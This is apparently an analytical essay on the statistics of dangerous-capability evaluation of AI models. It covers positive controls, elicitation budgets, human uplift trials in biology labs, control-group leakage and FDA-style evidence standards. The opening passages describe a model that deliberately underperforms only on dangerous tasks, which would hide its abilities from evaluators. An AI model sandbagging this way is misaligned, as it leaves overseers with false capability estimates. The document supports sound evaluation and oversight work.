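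Positive controls are better at detecting broken tools than at detecting a model that deliberately underperforms. An older model's success shows that the set-up works, but not whether the new model performed as well as it could. Giving the new model planted tasks is a better check, because a model that underperforms on everything will fail those too. But a model that underperforms only on dangerous tasks will solve the harmless planted ones and appear to be performing at its full ability.

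Evaluators can narrow this gap by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills, such as finding the same type of flaw in order to repair it. A model that solves 40 percent of the harmless tasks and none of the dangerous ones may be hiding its ability, though refusals could produce the same pattern. Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous type of task and rewarding success may then bring out an ability that prompting did not.

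Evaluators can also test themselves. One team trains copies of a model to hide a known, harmless ability, and another team, which doesn't know what is hidden or in which copies, tries to bring it out. If the second team succeeds in 8 cases out of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 44 to 97 percent, so a few such exercises prove little. The surrogate problem also applies here, because an ability that people deliberately hid may be easier to recover than one that a model hides without being trained to. This is probably the greatest weakness in the comparison with drug trials, and E14 contains no remedy for it.

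A model may underperform in an evaluation because the developer's employees don't look very hard for a result that would delay their own product. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. This helps, but an outside team with a fixed budget and a reward for eliciting successes would help more.

### Better methods after the test

The usual objection to all this, that users will find better methods after release, is correct, and no amount of effort before release fully answers it. A clean result shows what evaluators could get out of the model in the weeks they had, while thousands of people with new tools will have years. AISI adds that as token prices fall, more people will be able to afford budgets that are prohibitive today.

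Evaluators can respond with a safety buffer and an expiry date. They test well beyond what attackers can do now, and state how long the result should hold. Let $A$ be the budget an attacker could afford today and $B$ the budget tested. Let $h$ be an allowance for better methods, expressed as the number of times more tokens an attacker would need today for the same result, and $s$ the yearly growth in the number of tokens that a given sum buys. The result expires after $t$ years, when $A\,h\,s^t$ reaches $B$:

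$$t=\frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{B}{A\,h}\right)}{\ln s}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker can afford 100 million tokens, the evaluator tests with 1 billion, and the number of tokens the same money buys triples each year. If methods don't improve, the result stays current for about 25 months. If better methods are worth four times as many tokens, it stays current for 10 months, and if they are worth ten times as many, it is already out of date when published.

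Price lists give a rough idea of $s$, but $h$ is harder to estimate. One way is to run last year's model with this year's methods on the same tasks and measure how much less budget it needs to reach its old score. Newer models have gained more from extra effort than older ones, so this estimate will tend to be too low, and the buffer should be larger to compensate. The formula also assumes that better methods only make existing successes cheaper. If a new technique lets models solve a type of task they could not solve before at any budget, the result should expire at once, whatever its date.

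An expiry date is useful only if somebody can act on it. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can test it again and, if it fails, add safeguards or withdraw it. Once the weights have been released for download, a new test can only reveal the capabilities of a model already in circulation. The buffer for such a model therefore has to cover the whole period in which anyone might use it.

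## Running trials with human participants

Giving an agent better tools and a billion tokens can show what the model can do at its best, but not how much an untrained person could do with it. The direct way to find that out is to randomly assign people to work with or without the model. Very few groups have done this in a working laboratory, and only one has publicly reported such a trial with more than about ten participants.

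### The Active Site trial

The study that most closely follows the form of a drug trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together, the tasks model the work of making a virus, using only harmless materials.

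Most participants were undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and worked alone with no instruction beyond safety training. Everybody took a four-hour course in using AI before randomisation. One arm of 77 people had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other arm of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

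An independent statistician assigned participants to the arms with a program that drew on a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can check that nobody tampered with the assignments. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but they handed in their samples under secret codes. Two couriers then mixed the samples from both arms, and the people who assessed and analysed them didn't know which arm each sample came from. The researchers preregistered the trial and later registered the statistical analysis plan, before breaking the blind.

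The plan follows E9(R1). Its primary estimand is the difference between the arms in the proportion of participants who completed all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). It uses a treatment policy strategy for participants who dropped out or broke the rules.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
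| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The top row compares 4 people with 5, so it is very weak evidence either way. Cell culture came closest to a clear effect, and people with AI also finished it about six days sooner on average.

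These figures come from the full analysis set, which contains all randomised participants. The researchers also analysed a per-protocol set of the 128 people who kept up their attendance, usually at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that set, 79.7 percent of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet arm (p = 0.025). This difference is suggestive, but dropping people after randomisation can undo the balance between the arms, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. The choice of set hardly matters for the primary outcome, since the risk ratio is 0.80 in the per-protocol set. Under E9, this agreement is most important in noninferiority trials, where dropouts in both arms make the arms look alike.

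Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches the primary result's by coincidence.) The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both findings suggest a modest benefit, but both are exploratory, and the 22 steps aren't independent evidence because the same people took them.

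The researchers made several changes along the way. On the second day they added an easier micropipetting standard that let people move on to later tasks, and before anyone submitted a cloning sample they reduced the amount of DNA required. They replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test because there were too few completions for the original approximation. After the sessions ended, they lowered the passing mark for virus production to a fifth of its original value, because the small volumes they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. They made all these changes before breaking the blind, which is consistent with E9. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter. It would prohibit changing a metric mid-study and, where a change is unavoidable, would require results under both versions. Reporting both seems to take little effort,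 and it would let readers see whether the new mark mattered.

### How the planning went wrong

The trial was large enough for the effect its designers expected. They assumed from pilot simulations that 18.8 percent of the internet arm and 40.4 percent of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. With 75 people per arm and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the trial had 90 percent power to detect a difference of that size.

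Subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters surveyed in a companion study were less optimistic, predicting 12 and 27 percent. At those rates, the same sample has only about 76 percent power. The real rates were even lower. The planners had assumed that 58.5 percent of the internet arm would succeed at molecular cloning and 42 percent at virus production, but about 18 and 12 percent did.

Hong and colleagues calculated the trial's remaining power from the internet arm's actual success rate. They express the effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) in one arm divided by the odds in the other. The trial had about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to completion rising from 6.6 to roughly 12 percent, and 73 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The planned effect was an odds ratio of about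 2.9, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of the planned relative size.

As a partial remedy, E9 lets a sponsor check the assumptions behind the sample size midway through a trial without breaking the blind, by looking at the success rate in both arms combined. The plan implied that about 30 percent of all participants would complete the core tasks, but 9 of 153 did, or 6 percent. Staff would probably have noticed the shortfall in cloning well before the last week. They couldn't easily have added people, since everyone had started together, but a plan could include a rule for adding sessions when the combined rate is too low.

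### What the result can rule out

Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial, meant to detect a benefit from AI if there was one. They set no margin for the largest acceptable uplift, so a result of "no significant difference" can't rule out that AI helps novices in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues don't claim that AI gives no help, but a developer could quote the result as evidence that it doesn't.

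If the margin had been a doubling of the success rate, the trial would have failed to rule out an increase that large. The 95 percent interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62, and even the more lenient one-sided limit, which allows a 5 percent risk of false clearance, is about 2.2.

The trial would pass with a margin of 10 percentage points, because the interval for the *difference* between the arms runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. It also excludes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, give as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. A developer who chose the margin after seeing these results could therefore report whichever verdict it preferred.

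The type of margin also determines which trials are practical. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the true success rates without and with AI, and $M$ the largest acceptable ratio between them. For 90 percent power and a 5 percent risk of false clearance, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.64+1.28)^2\left(\dfrac{1-p_0}{p_0}+\dfrac{1-p_1}{p_1}\right)}{\left(\ln M-\ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^2}$$

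For a margin in percentage points, the bracket becomes $p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)$, and the denominator is the square of the gap between the margin and the true difference. The table assumes that AI makes no difference.

| Success rate in both arms | People per arm to exclude a doubling | People per arm to exclude a 10-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 505 | 105 |
| 15% | 200 | 220 |
| 30% | 85 | 360 |

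When the task is hard, ruling out a doubling of the success rate takes many participants and ruling out a 10-point rise takes few. The reverse is true for an easier task. The ratio is probably the better choice for a dangerous capability. A real attacker has to buy equipment, avoid detection and join the steps together, so the success rate without AI should be far below 6.6 percent, and a 10-point margin from a well-stocked teaching exercise means little at that level. A ratio might carry over to real attacks, though nobody has shown that it does.

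These sample sizes also grow quickly if the model helps a little. If AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, as the pooled estimate suggests, a trial needs about 1,700 people per arm to rule out a doubling from a 6.6 percent base rate.

The trial also had no positive control. A third arm with an experienced biologist to answer questions would have shown whether *any* help could raise completion within eight weeks. If expert coaching had made no difference either, the null result would be stronger evidence that eight weeks was too short than that the AI was unhelpful.

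### A large effect on computer tasks

In the same month, a study of similar models reported a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

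The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is closer to a factor of 3.4 but still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the AI group scored 0.277 and the control group 0.051, while experts with internet access averaged 0.222.

The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background gave all the written and multiple-choice answers, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Another 47 people, with scientific training and programming experience, typically did one coding task each under a single condition. Results from ten people are weak evidence about novices in general, however many questions they answer, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Some participants also had experience in testing language models. But the effect is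 too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

The two results can both be right because the studies measured different things.

| | Active Site trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 | 57 |
| Time | Up to 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Endpoint | Completing three laboratory tasks | Accuracy of answers and code |
| AI models | Leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers | Much the same models, through a shared platform |
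| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |

In a laboratory, a novice has to carry out the model's answer and notice when it is wrong, whereas on a quiz the answer itself is the endpoint and the novice can copy it. In the Active Site trial, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, and participants with AI requested the right materials at about the same rate as those without it. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

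Measured uplift also depends on the control group's other resources. In the computer-based study, AI gave no advantage on one long virology task (0.534 with AI, 0.582 without), and Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the task is weak evidence. If their explanation is right, some of the uplift elsewhere came from finding information that a librarian could also have found.

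Together, the studies help show whether a virology quiz is a good surrogate for laboratory skill. With AI, novices' quiz scores rose about fivefold, while completion of the laboratory tasks didn't measurably rise. The studies don't settle the question, because they had different participants and the laboratory trial was too small, but they give a reason not to use a quiz score to predict what someone could make.

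But Zhang and colleagues also found that, on most benchmarks, the models alone did better than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253. Novices were discarding correct answers or not asking for them properly. A novice trial therefore measures what today's novices get out of a model, which may be much less than a practised user would get. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, with assisted novices at 0.278 and the best model alone at 0.211, but a few participants had found its questions posted online.

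Weak elicitation probably affected the Active Site trial too. The heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than a single hacking agent may use on one attempt. 40 percent of participants in the AI arm never uploaded a picture. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-only condition shows whether the users added anything or merely passed on the model's work. It suits computer tasks, and for hacking it may be the most important of the three conditions, since an agent can attack a server without a human partner. A chatbot can't do cell culture by itself, so a laboratory trial would need robots for that condition or have to omit it.

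### Should these studies test hypotheses at all?

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), led its researchers to reject the drug-trial approach. They randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The three-day task was to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had done so.

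The 95 percent interval for the first-attempt difference runs from about −16 to +73 percentage points, so the results are compatible with a wide range of effects. With five people per arm, the number of successes must differ by at least four between arms for Fisher's exact test to reach significance at the 5 percent level. The observers also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which makes the completion rates hard to interpret even as descriptive statistics.

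Romero-Severson and colleagues say that future studies would need more participants, but they argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They think researchers should record in detail how people use the AI, where they go wrong and why, and should treat these observations as being as important as the success rates. They add that regulators and designers don't currently use such studies to make a yes-or-no decision.

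Their observations do show what a success rate would miss. An earlier, multimodal version of ChatGPT, which could see and talk, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This suggests that a developer could add a safeguard by making the model refuse to give instructions for operating specific laboratory machines. The Active Site trial also supports collecting detailed observations, because its step-by-step records were more informative than its 9 completions.

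But statisticians randomise and test precisely because people vary. Patients also differ in age, severity of illness and willingness to take their pills, and E9 exists to get reliable answers despite that. Without a test, a reader of the Los Alamos results has no protection against mistaking a lucky group of five for an effect of AI. The claim about yes-or-no decisions is also hard to reconcile with how developers behave. They cite uplift studies when they make such decisions, including whether to release a model and which safeguards to apply.

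The pilot's rule for sample size is an example of the errors that occur without a formal framework. It sets the size of the AI group at the inverse of the probability that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt, so if that probability is 1 percent, the group should have at least 100 people. The rule is meant to detect success that occurs about 1 percent of the time, but the probability of giving up is different from the probability of success. A group of 100 is also too small to detect success that rare, since the rule of three calls for about 300 people.

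E9's distinction between exploratory and confirmatory work resolves most of this dispute. A pilot should describe mechanisms, find out where novices get stuck and estimate the base rate, which the Active Site planners badly needed. A separate trial should then test any claim that a model's uplift is below some limit. *Principles and Guidelines* asks for both kinds of work. It calls for preregistration and a power calculation, as well as chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain how an effect came about.

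The two approaches conflict over the choice of task. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because uplift is easiest to see from a base rate near zero. That is sensible for detecting a large effect, but it is the worst choice for excluding a doubling, since the required sample grows without limit as the base rate approaches zero. Before choosing a task, researchers have to decide whether they want to detect uplift or rule it out.

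### Which mistake a stricter test prevents

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, stricter than the usual 0.05. It also asks researchers to report exact p-values and describe the evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong. Replications, and preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, may use a less strict threshold. The paper recommends the stricter threshold because AI evaluation is a young field in which researchers have many choices to make, and an early false finding could mislead later researchers.

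That reasoning is sound for a claim that AI tutors raise exam results, but for a dangerous capability it protects against the less serious mistake. At any given sample size, a stricter significance level makes an uplift trial less likely to raise a false alarm and more likely to miss a real danger.

With the Active Site plan's 75 people per arm and the effect its designers expected, a one-sided test at 5 percent misses a real uplift about 10 percent of the time, and a two-sided test at 0.5 percent misses it about 43 percent of the time. Bringing the stricter test's miss rate down to 10 percent takes around 140 people per arm.

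Vaccaro and colleagues want to reverse the usual priorities because missing a real uplift is worse than a false alarm. They recommend at least 95 percent power at the ordinary 5 percent level, lenient corrections for multiple tests, and publication of uncorrected p-values beside corrected ones. For the effect that Active Site expected, a two-sided test would need about 110 people per arm to meet this standard. That is fewer people than the 0.005 standard with 90 percent power requires, and the test would miss half as many real effects.

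The stricter level is useful if a trial starts by assuming that the model is dangerous. In such a rule-out trial, a Type I error is a false clearance, so a level of 0.005 would limit the risk of clearing a dangerous model to 1 in 200. At a 6.6 percent base rate, ruling out a doubling at that level takes about 880 people per arm instead of 505. Both papers recommend equivalence tests when researchers want to claim that an effect is small or absent, so they disagree less than the difference in their numbers would imply. *Principles and Guidelines* would be safer to apply to dangerous capabilities if it tied the stricter level to whichever claim clears a model.

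Most existing trials fall far short of either standard. Detecting the default effect sizes in *Principles and Guidelines* with 90 percent power at the 0.005 level requires roughly 210 to 370 people per arm. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks. Four have no reported sample size, and only OpenAI's 2024 study has public data. *Principles and Guidelines* has not yet been piloted, and it calls for expert review and pilot testing before it is used for governance decisions.

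### Changing models and leaking control groups

Some of the hardest problems barely exist in drug trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one in the summer of 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, seven of which concerned misuse. The median study had 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the account mostly reflects universities and independent institutes.

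The interviewees' most distinctive complaint was that the treatment can change during the study. One interviewee, preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that the model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues point out that if everyone in the AI arm switches on the same day, the comparison between the arms remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of two models. If people enrol at different times, those in the same arm receive different treatments, and the comparison may no longer have a clear meaning.

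Hong and colleagues defined their treatment as access to whatever three companies had released, so they added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the study ended. That is a legitimate estimand, and it resembles the access a real novice would have had. But it can't support a claim about any particular model, which a developer needs in order to clear that model. For that purpose, the developer should guarantee a fixed version throughout the study, as Paskov and colleagues also propose.

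Control groups are a problem because anyone can use AI. A patient on placebo usually can't get hold of an unapproved drug, as one interviewee remarked, but somebody in an internet-only group has a chatbot in their pocket. If a share $c$ of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of AI, then

$$\text{observed difference}=(1-c)\times\text{true difference}$$

If 30 percent of the controls cheat, a true uplift of 10 percentage points looks like 7. In a rule-out trial, this error makes the model more likely to pass.

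Active Site supplied its own laptops and phones, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and forbade homework. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 controls still admitted to some use of AI, and excluding them changed no conclusion. The true number could be higher, since some participants may not have admitted it. Interviewees also suggested letting participants confess after the study without losing their pay, and scheduling sessions so that the two groups don't meet. The main analysis should still include the people who confess, just as it includes those who drop out. A secondary analysis can estimate how much the controls' use of AI affected the results.

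Even if the control group follows every rule, researchers must decide which tools it may use. Search engines now show AI answers above their results, so researchers have to switch these off to create an "internet only" condition, and fewer and fewer people use the internet that way. The alternative is to compare each new model with the tools people already have, including last year's AI. One interviewee described the risk of this approach as a "boiling frog" problem. If five successive models each raise success by a fifth over the one before, every comparison looks harmless, but together they multiply success by about 2.5. A similar drift can occur in noninferiority trials, where each new drug can be slightly worse than the last. Comparing every model with the same baseline, such as the tools available in a stated year, prevents this drift.

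Participants' expectations are harder to control, since nobody can blind participants to the presence of a chatbot. People who believe in AI may try harder with it or trust it too much. In the Active Site trial, the internet arm's belief that AI would have helped them grew between week 2 and week 8, while the AI arm's belief that it was helping declined. Whether to remove the effects of expectations depends on the estimand. Real attackers have expectations too, so a trial of what people can accomplish should probably keep those effects.

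Attackers won't volunteer for these trials, so researchers recruit students and professionals instead. Several interviewees worried about how well these participants and the tasks matched the real threat. One also warned that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on others. Recruiting more participants doesn't help with either problem.

### The price of an answer

Participants in the Active Site trial attended 37 sessions on average, or about 148 hours each, for a total of more than 22,000 hours, not counting the staff, equipment and laboratory. A trial of the same length with 505 people per arm, enough to rule out a doubling if the AI makes no difference, would take about 150,000 participant hours. No developer is likely to do this for each release, and Romero-Severson and colleagues say that even ordinary studies aren't viable for every new model.

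The delay may matter more than the money. The Active Site sessions ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. A drug stays the same while its trial is being written up, but AI developers keep releasing new models. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model overnight, whereas an uplift study needs a new group of participants each time, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said. Users also change, and a person who has spent another year with AI may get more out of the same model. A trial of today's novices therefore doesn't measure how much a model will help people over the next few years, which is what a developer needs to know at release.

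Two groups suggest using a few large trials to interpret many inexpensive tests. Romero-Severson and colleagues would have a consortium run large experiments, identify exactly where AI helps people, and build a benchmark from those points for later models. Vaccaro and colleagues would fit a regression that predicts a model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and run a new trial only when the prediction crosses a set limit. Both proposals depend on trial data. A regression on four benchmarks must estimate at least four coefficients, and each uplift trial of a given model supplies one data point, with an uncertainty interval that may be as wide as Active Site's.

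As a simpler arrangement until there are more trials, a developer could let one trial cover later models until one scores above a range fixed in advance on a named set of tests. The range would have to be narrow, because the computer-based study showed that novices can gain a great deal on such tests, while the laboratory evidence remains unclear. A new kind of assistance, such as software that watches through a camera and corrects someone's technique, should end the coverage even if test scores do not change.

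## Deciding how much evidence is enough

A developer seldom has the trial it would want when it must decide whether to release a model. It may have some benchmark scores, a hacking test and an uplift study of last year's model. A statistician can work out how strong this evidence is for or against the model being dangerous, but how strong it must be before anyone acts depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

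FDA's edition of E9 gives 5 percent as the conventional Type I error rate, but adds that the precise choice may depend on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand and on the intended impact of the result. It gives no method for turning these factors into a number. FDA does that partly by judgement, and in 2026 it proposed several changes to its approach.

### How FDA varies the standard

US law doesn't set a number either. A sponsor must provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. According to FDA's draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (June 2026), approval also requires that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.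 FDA can therefore rightly reach different decisions on two drugs with identical evidence of benefit.

FDA traditionally wanted two successful trials. Prasad and Makary (2026) explain the statistical reason in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. One trial of a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of wrongly favouring it, while the chance that two trials both do so is only about 6 in 10,000. In February 2026, Makary, then FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, then head of its centre for biologics, announced that one trial would become the default if the sponsor also had supporting evidence, such as a well-understood mechanism or results in a related disease. FDA could still require a second trial, for example when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measured only a surrogate endpoint.

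Prasad and Makary argue that the two-trial rule suits a world in which companies test inert substances, and that modern laboratory work screens most of those out. This matters because the share of successes that are false depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter trials with 90 percent power and the usual one-sided 2.5 percent significance level, and only 100 of them work. If each drug gets one trial, about 90 working drugs and 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the successes are false. A second trial would bring that share below 1 percent. But if 500 of the drugs work, one trial is enough to keep it under 3 percent. In its June draft, FDA similarly warns that a single trial at the 2.5 percent level may not be strict enough for a drug that had little chance of working beforehand.

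Much of this formalised existing practice. Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) found that from 2017, approvals were most often based on one study. FDA took comments on the June draft until 22 September, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The law firm thinks the draft could shift the burden onto FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

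FDA notes that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than an exact repeat, because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both. The same is true of capability tests. Two rule-out tests, each with a 5 percent risk of false clearance, reduce the combined risk to 0.25 percent only if they fail independently. Running the same tasks through the same broken grader twice adds almost no evidence, so the second test should come from another team with its own tasks and tools.

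FDA also accepts more uncertainty when a disease is severe, rare or without good treatments. Suppose a trial of a rare disease can enrol only 30 patients per group, and the drug raises the recovery rate from 40 to 70 percent. The trial has about 69 percent power at the usual significance level, and 88 percent if FDA allows a 10 percent risk of a false positive (an illustrative figure, since FDA gives none). A patient with a fatal disease and no other treatment may reasonably prefer the higher risk. For some individualised genetic therapies, FDA proposed a separate framework in February 2026 that relies more on a well-understood mechanism. The sponsor still has to show substantial evidence, however rare the disease.

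Accelerated approval is another form of flexibility. FDA approves a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and the sponsor can produce the confirming evidence while the drug is on sale. The legal standard stays the same, but FDA temporarily accepts a less direct endpoint. A two-stage release of an AI model would work similarly.

FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a January draft, goes furthest towards an explicit decision rule. E9 already allowed Bayesian methods as long as the reasons were clear and the conclusions robust. FDA had also used them in 2022 when it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections. The main analysis of Rebyota's final trial formally included data from an earlier one.

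The January draft describes three ways to define success in a Bayesian trial. A sponsor can set the criterion so that the Type I error rate stays at the usual 2.5 percent. It can require a high enough probability, given all the evidence, that the benefit exceeds some minimum. The third approach, which is easy to apply to AI, is to assign one loss to approving a drug that doesn't work and another to rejecting one that does, then choose the criterion with the lowest expected loss.

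### A rule based on the cost of each mistake

Let $p$ be the probability, after testing, that a model is at or above the capability threshold. Let $L_c$ be the cost of a false clearance and $L_a$ the cost of a false alarm. Clearing the model has an expected cost of $pL_c$, and refusing to clear it has an expected cost of $(1-p)L_a$. Clearing is the better choice when

$$pL_c<(1-p)L_a,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}<\frac{L_a}{L_c}$$

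If a false clearance is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the model should be cleared only if the odds that it exceeds the threshold are below 1 to 50 (a probability of about 2 percent).

To get those odds, the evaluator starts with the odds before testing and divides them by the strength of the evidence for absence:

$$K=\frac{\text{chance of this result if the model is below the threshold}}{\text{chance of this result if it is at or above the threshold}}$$

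Suppose experts put the prior odds that the model is dangerous at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent. Lowering those odds to 1 to 50 takes a $K$ of 50/9, or about 5.6.

The test with 299 clean attempts and a 1 percent threshold can meet this requirement. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent produces that result 74 percent of the time, and a model exactly at the threshold does so 5 percent of the time, so $K$ is about 15. But if harmless models typically succeed 0.5 percent of the time, the same result has a $K$ of only 4.5, which isn't enough. The evaluator therefore has to specify a success rate for a harmless model as well as for a dangerous one.

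The required $K$ is the cost ratio multiplied by the prior odds, so it changes a lot with both.

| Prior probability of danger | False clearance costs 10 times as much | 50 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 1 | below 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 5.6 | 111 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 21 | 429 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |

A value below 1 means that the developer could clear the model without testing it. The arithmetic is correct, but this would be a poor policy because a developer could avoid testing just by being confident that its model is safe. A sensible standard would require a minimum amount of evidence whatever the prior, as the FDA does for rare diseases.

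The same calculation can set the error rate, in place of the conventional 5 percent. If a test passes harmless models 90 percent of the time and has a false clearance risk of $\alpha$, a pass gives a $K$ of at least $0.9/\alpha$. A $K$ of 5.6 therefore allows an $\alpha$ as high as 16 percent, while a $K$ of 111 requires 0.8 percent or less. The 5 percent convention was not chosen this way, but with a cost ratio of 50 it happens to be right for a prior probability of about 26 percent.

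All of this assumes that the test works. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the test would pass every model, because the elicitation was too weak or the model hid its ability. The $K$ from 299 clean attempts then falls from 15 to 5.3, just short of the 5.6 that the example requires. If that chance is above 18 percent, no number of clean attempts can bring $K$ up to 5.6, and the money is better spent on a positive control than on more attempts.

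### Why people dispute the costs and the prior

The harm from a false clearance is hard to estimate because the worst outcomes are rare and enormous. The relevant figure is the average harm over all possible outcomes, and most dangerous models will probably never cause a pandemic, since an attacker has to want one, obtain the materials and avoid arrest. Someone who thinks a model could contribute to a pandemic might nevertheless say that 50 is far too low. A small disagreement about the probability of the worst case can change the average by a factor of ten.

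False alarms also do harm. FDA weighs the harm of delaying an effective drug, and many patients with serious diseases have told the agency they would accept less certainty for earlier access. Delaying an AI model can deprive people of a useful tool, including defenders who would have used it to find security flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives another reason to avoid false alarms: if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but every developer can make it about the others and benefits from believing it.

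The developer's own costs also differ from everyone else's. Suppose it bears the full cost of a false alarm but only a tenth of the cost of a false clearance, with the public bearing the rest. Its private cost ratio is then 5 instead of 50, and it would minimize its own expected cost by clearing models with up to a 17 percent chance of being dangerous. Even an honest developer could end up using that threshold, so an outside body should set the ratio, or at least publish one of its own.

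The ratio also depends on whether the developer can undo the decision. If close monitoring would let the developer withdraw a model in time to prevent four fifths of the harm, a ratio of 50 falls to 10, and the required $K$ in the example falls from 5.6 to 1.1. If anyone can download the model's weights, the ratio stays at 50.

A drug sponsor can often base its prior on earlier trials or on other drugs of the same class. FDA also suggests a sceptical prior, under which a large benefit is unlikely, when closely related drugs have failed. AI evaluators have few past harms to count, and each new model is usually more capable than the last. For a dangerous capability, the sceptical assumption is that the model has it. If the previous model came close to the threshold, an evaluator should probably start with a probability nearer 50 percent than 10 that the new model has the capability.

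FDA wants sponsors to explore how a Bayesian design performs under several plausible priors, including pessimistic ones, and the same practice is useful for AI. Suppose three assessors give a model a 3, 10 and 30 percent chance of being dangerous before testing. At a cost ratio of 50, they need a $K$ of 1.5, 5.6 and 21 to clear it. After a result with a $K$ of 15, the first two would clear the model and the third wouldn't. They agree about the data, and a reader can see that they differ only in their priors.

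### Who bears the doubt

When the evidence is weak, the burden of proof often decides the outcome. Suppose the threshold is a 15 percent success rate, and an agent breaks into 4 of 50 practice servers. Its observed success rate is 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 19 percent. Because that interval includes 15 percent, nobody can tell from this test whether the agent's true success rate is above the threshold.

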